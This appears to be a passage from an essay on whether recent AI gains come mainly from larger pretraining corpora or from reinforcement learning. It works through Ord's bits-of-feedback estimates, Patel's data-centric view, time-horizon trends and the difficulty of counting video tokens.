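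Ord checked the figure of 3 bits per token against GPT-4's size. A trillion parameters take up about 3 × 10^13 bits, which is 3 bits for each of 10 trillion training tokens. This check is weak because a model doesn't fill all of that space with knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored about 2 bits per parameter, which would give GPT-4 only 0.2 bits per token. The gap between pretraining and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems would then fall from a factor of 30,000 to a factor of 2,000, which is still very large.

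Ord also warns against reading too much into the comparison. The figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less in either kind of training. A developer can also give partial credit, which supplies more than one bit per attempt. Bits also differ in value, because whether a proof worked is nearly always worth knowing, while the exact wording of a hasty message-board comment usually isn't.

Ord argued that reinforcement learning works so well anyway because it teaches a narrow skill in great depth. DeepMind's early Go system far surpassed human players but couldn't play noughts and crosses. Pretraining, by contrast, teaches something about every subject people have written about. He therefore expected models trained with more and more reinforcement learning to improve mainly in the areas developers had chosen.

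The evidence partly supports him. METR's new results show weaker performance on judgment than on coding, and Robin Hanson's *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (2026) observes that AI has gained little traction in most jobs other than coding. Even the leading models have different strengths. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scores a record 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability but 164 on the index for software, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Astra's success at the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against him, though those games, unlike most jobs, have fixed rules.

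### Whether reinforcement learning raises underlying ability

In Patel's 2023 debate, the Skeptic accepted that reinforcement learning could bring out what a language model already knew, but said nobody had shown it could raise the model's underlying ability. That was a fair summary of the public evidence at the time, but it is no longer tenable.

OpenAI made o1 by applying reinforcement learning to an existing model, GPT-4o, so a larger pretraining corpus can't explain the improvement. For short problems, it is plausible that GPT-4o would have found the same solutions given enough attempts, and that training only made them more frequent. But long problems can require so many attempts that making a solution more frequent is, in practice, the same as making it possible. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. Its chance of completing the proof is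 about 1 in 10^46, so no realistic number of attempts would be enough. If training raises its reliability to 99.99% per step, the chance is about 90%.

The Riemann proof is far longer than 1,000 steps. Anthropic hasn't said how much of Claude's mathematical skill comes from reinforcement learning, so the proof alone doesn't refute the Skeptic. But models have improved most in mathematics and coding, the fields where answers are easiest to check, as one would expect if reinforcement learning were responsible.

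The LessWrong essay *METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards, and predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of the training budget, so developers could increase it much faster than the budget as a whole. They can't keep increasing it that much faster once it takes up a large share of the budget.

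### Two readings of the record

On one reading, the claim that general intelligence needs hundreds of trillions of tokens has failed. DeepSeek roughly matched the leading models of early 2026 with 33 trillion tokens. The leading labs are also very unlikely to have trained on hundreds of trillions of unique tokens of public human text, because Epoch AI's estimate implies that only 60 to 100 trillion usable ones exist. Models' gains after GPT-4 came mostly from other sources.

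Patel takes the same record as evidence that data is important. He doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data, and thinks developers have instead "dramatically widened and improved the data distribution". He puts the corpora of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, without giving a source. If the upper end of that range is right, some models may already have been trained on the hundreds of trillions of tokens that people had called for.

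His main evidence is that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can copy data by collecting a leading model's answers through its public interface, but they can't copy its training methods this way. If methods drove progress, he argues, catching up would be harder. Such copying would also weaken the argument from DeepSeek, since a corpus of 33 trillion tokens could contain answers from models trained on much more data. But methods spread too. DeepSeek published its own design in detail, and researchers change employers. We should therefore expect a short lag whether data or methods matter more.

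The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because one counts tokens and the other counts information. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP for reinforcement learning on a model with 100 billion active parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, the model writes about 170 trillion tokens. By that count, the developer has used hundreds of trillions of tokens of data, nearly all of it written by the model. But at 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model has made only 17 billion attempts and received at most one bit of feedback on each. By Ord's figures, it could get as much information from about 6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

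Tokens are even harder to count in video. Nvidia trained its Cosmos models, which simulate the physical world for robots, on 20 million hours of video. Parekh gives this as 9,000 trillion tokens, or 125,000 per second of video, which is 30 times Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of public text. At Epoch AI's central rate of 22 tokens per second, the same footage would be 1.6 trillion tokens. If any token counted, Cosmos would have met the requirement by January 2025, though nobody considers it generally intelligent.

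Patel also argues that models don't need to learn as efficiently as people do to be useful. A company can train a model on every public code repository once and spread the cost over billions of uses, but no one would hire a person who had to read that much to become a competent programmer. Many office tasks are common enough to prepare for. For work that isn't, he says, the labs plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers find a way to learn from less data.

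### Why the record cannot separate the causes

Corpus size, compute, reinforcement learning, reasoning length and the amount of expert-written material all rose together after 2023. OpenAI attributes Astra to work on both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and Astra may have trained on far more text than any open model. Astral Codex Ten attributes the improvement since 2020 to compute, while Patel attributes it to data. Compute and data are hard to separate in reinforcement learning because a developer with more compute can generate more attempts to train on.

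The direct test would be to pretrain otherwise identical models on 10 trillion and 100 trillion unique tokens and then give them the same reinforcement learning. If the models had as many active parameters as GPT-4 reportedly has, pretraining the second would take about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a fifth of Astra's estimated training compute. A leading lab could afford that, but it would have to find 100 trillion unique tokens of text, and it has little commercial reason to publish the result.
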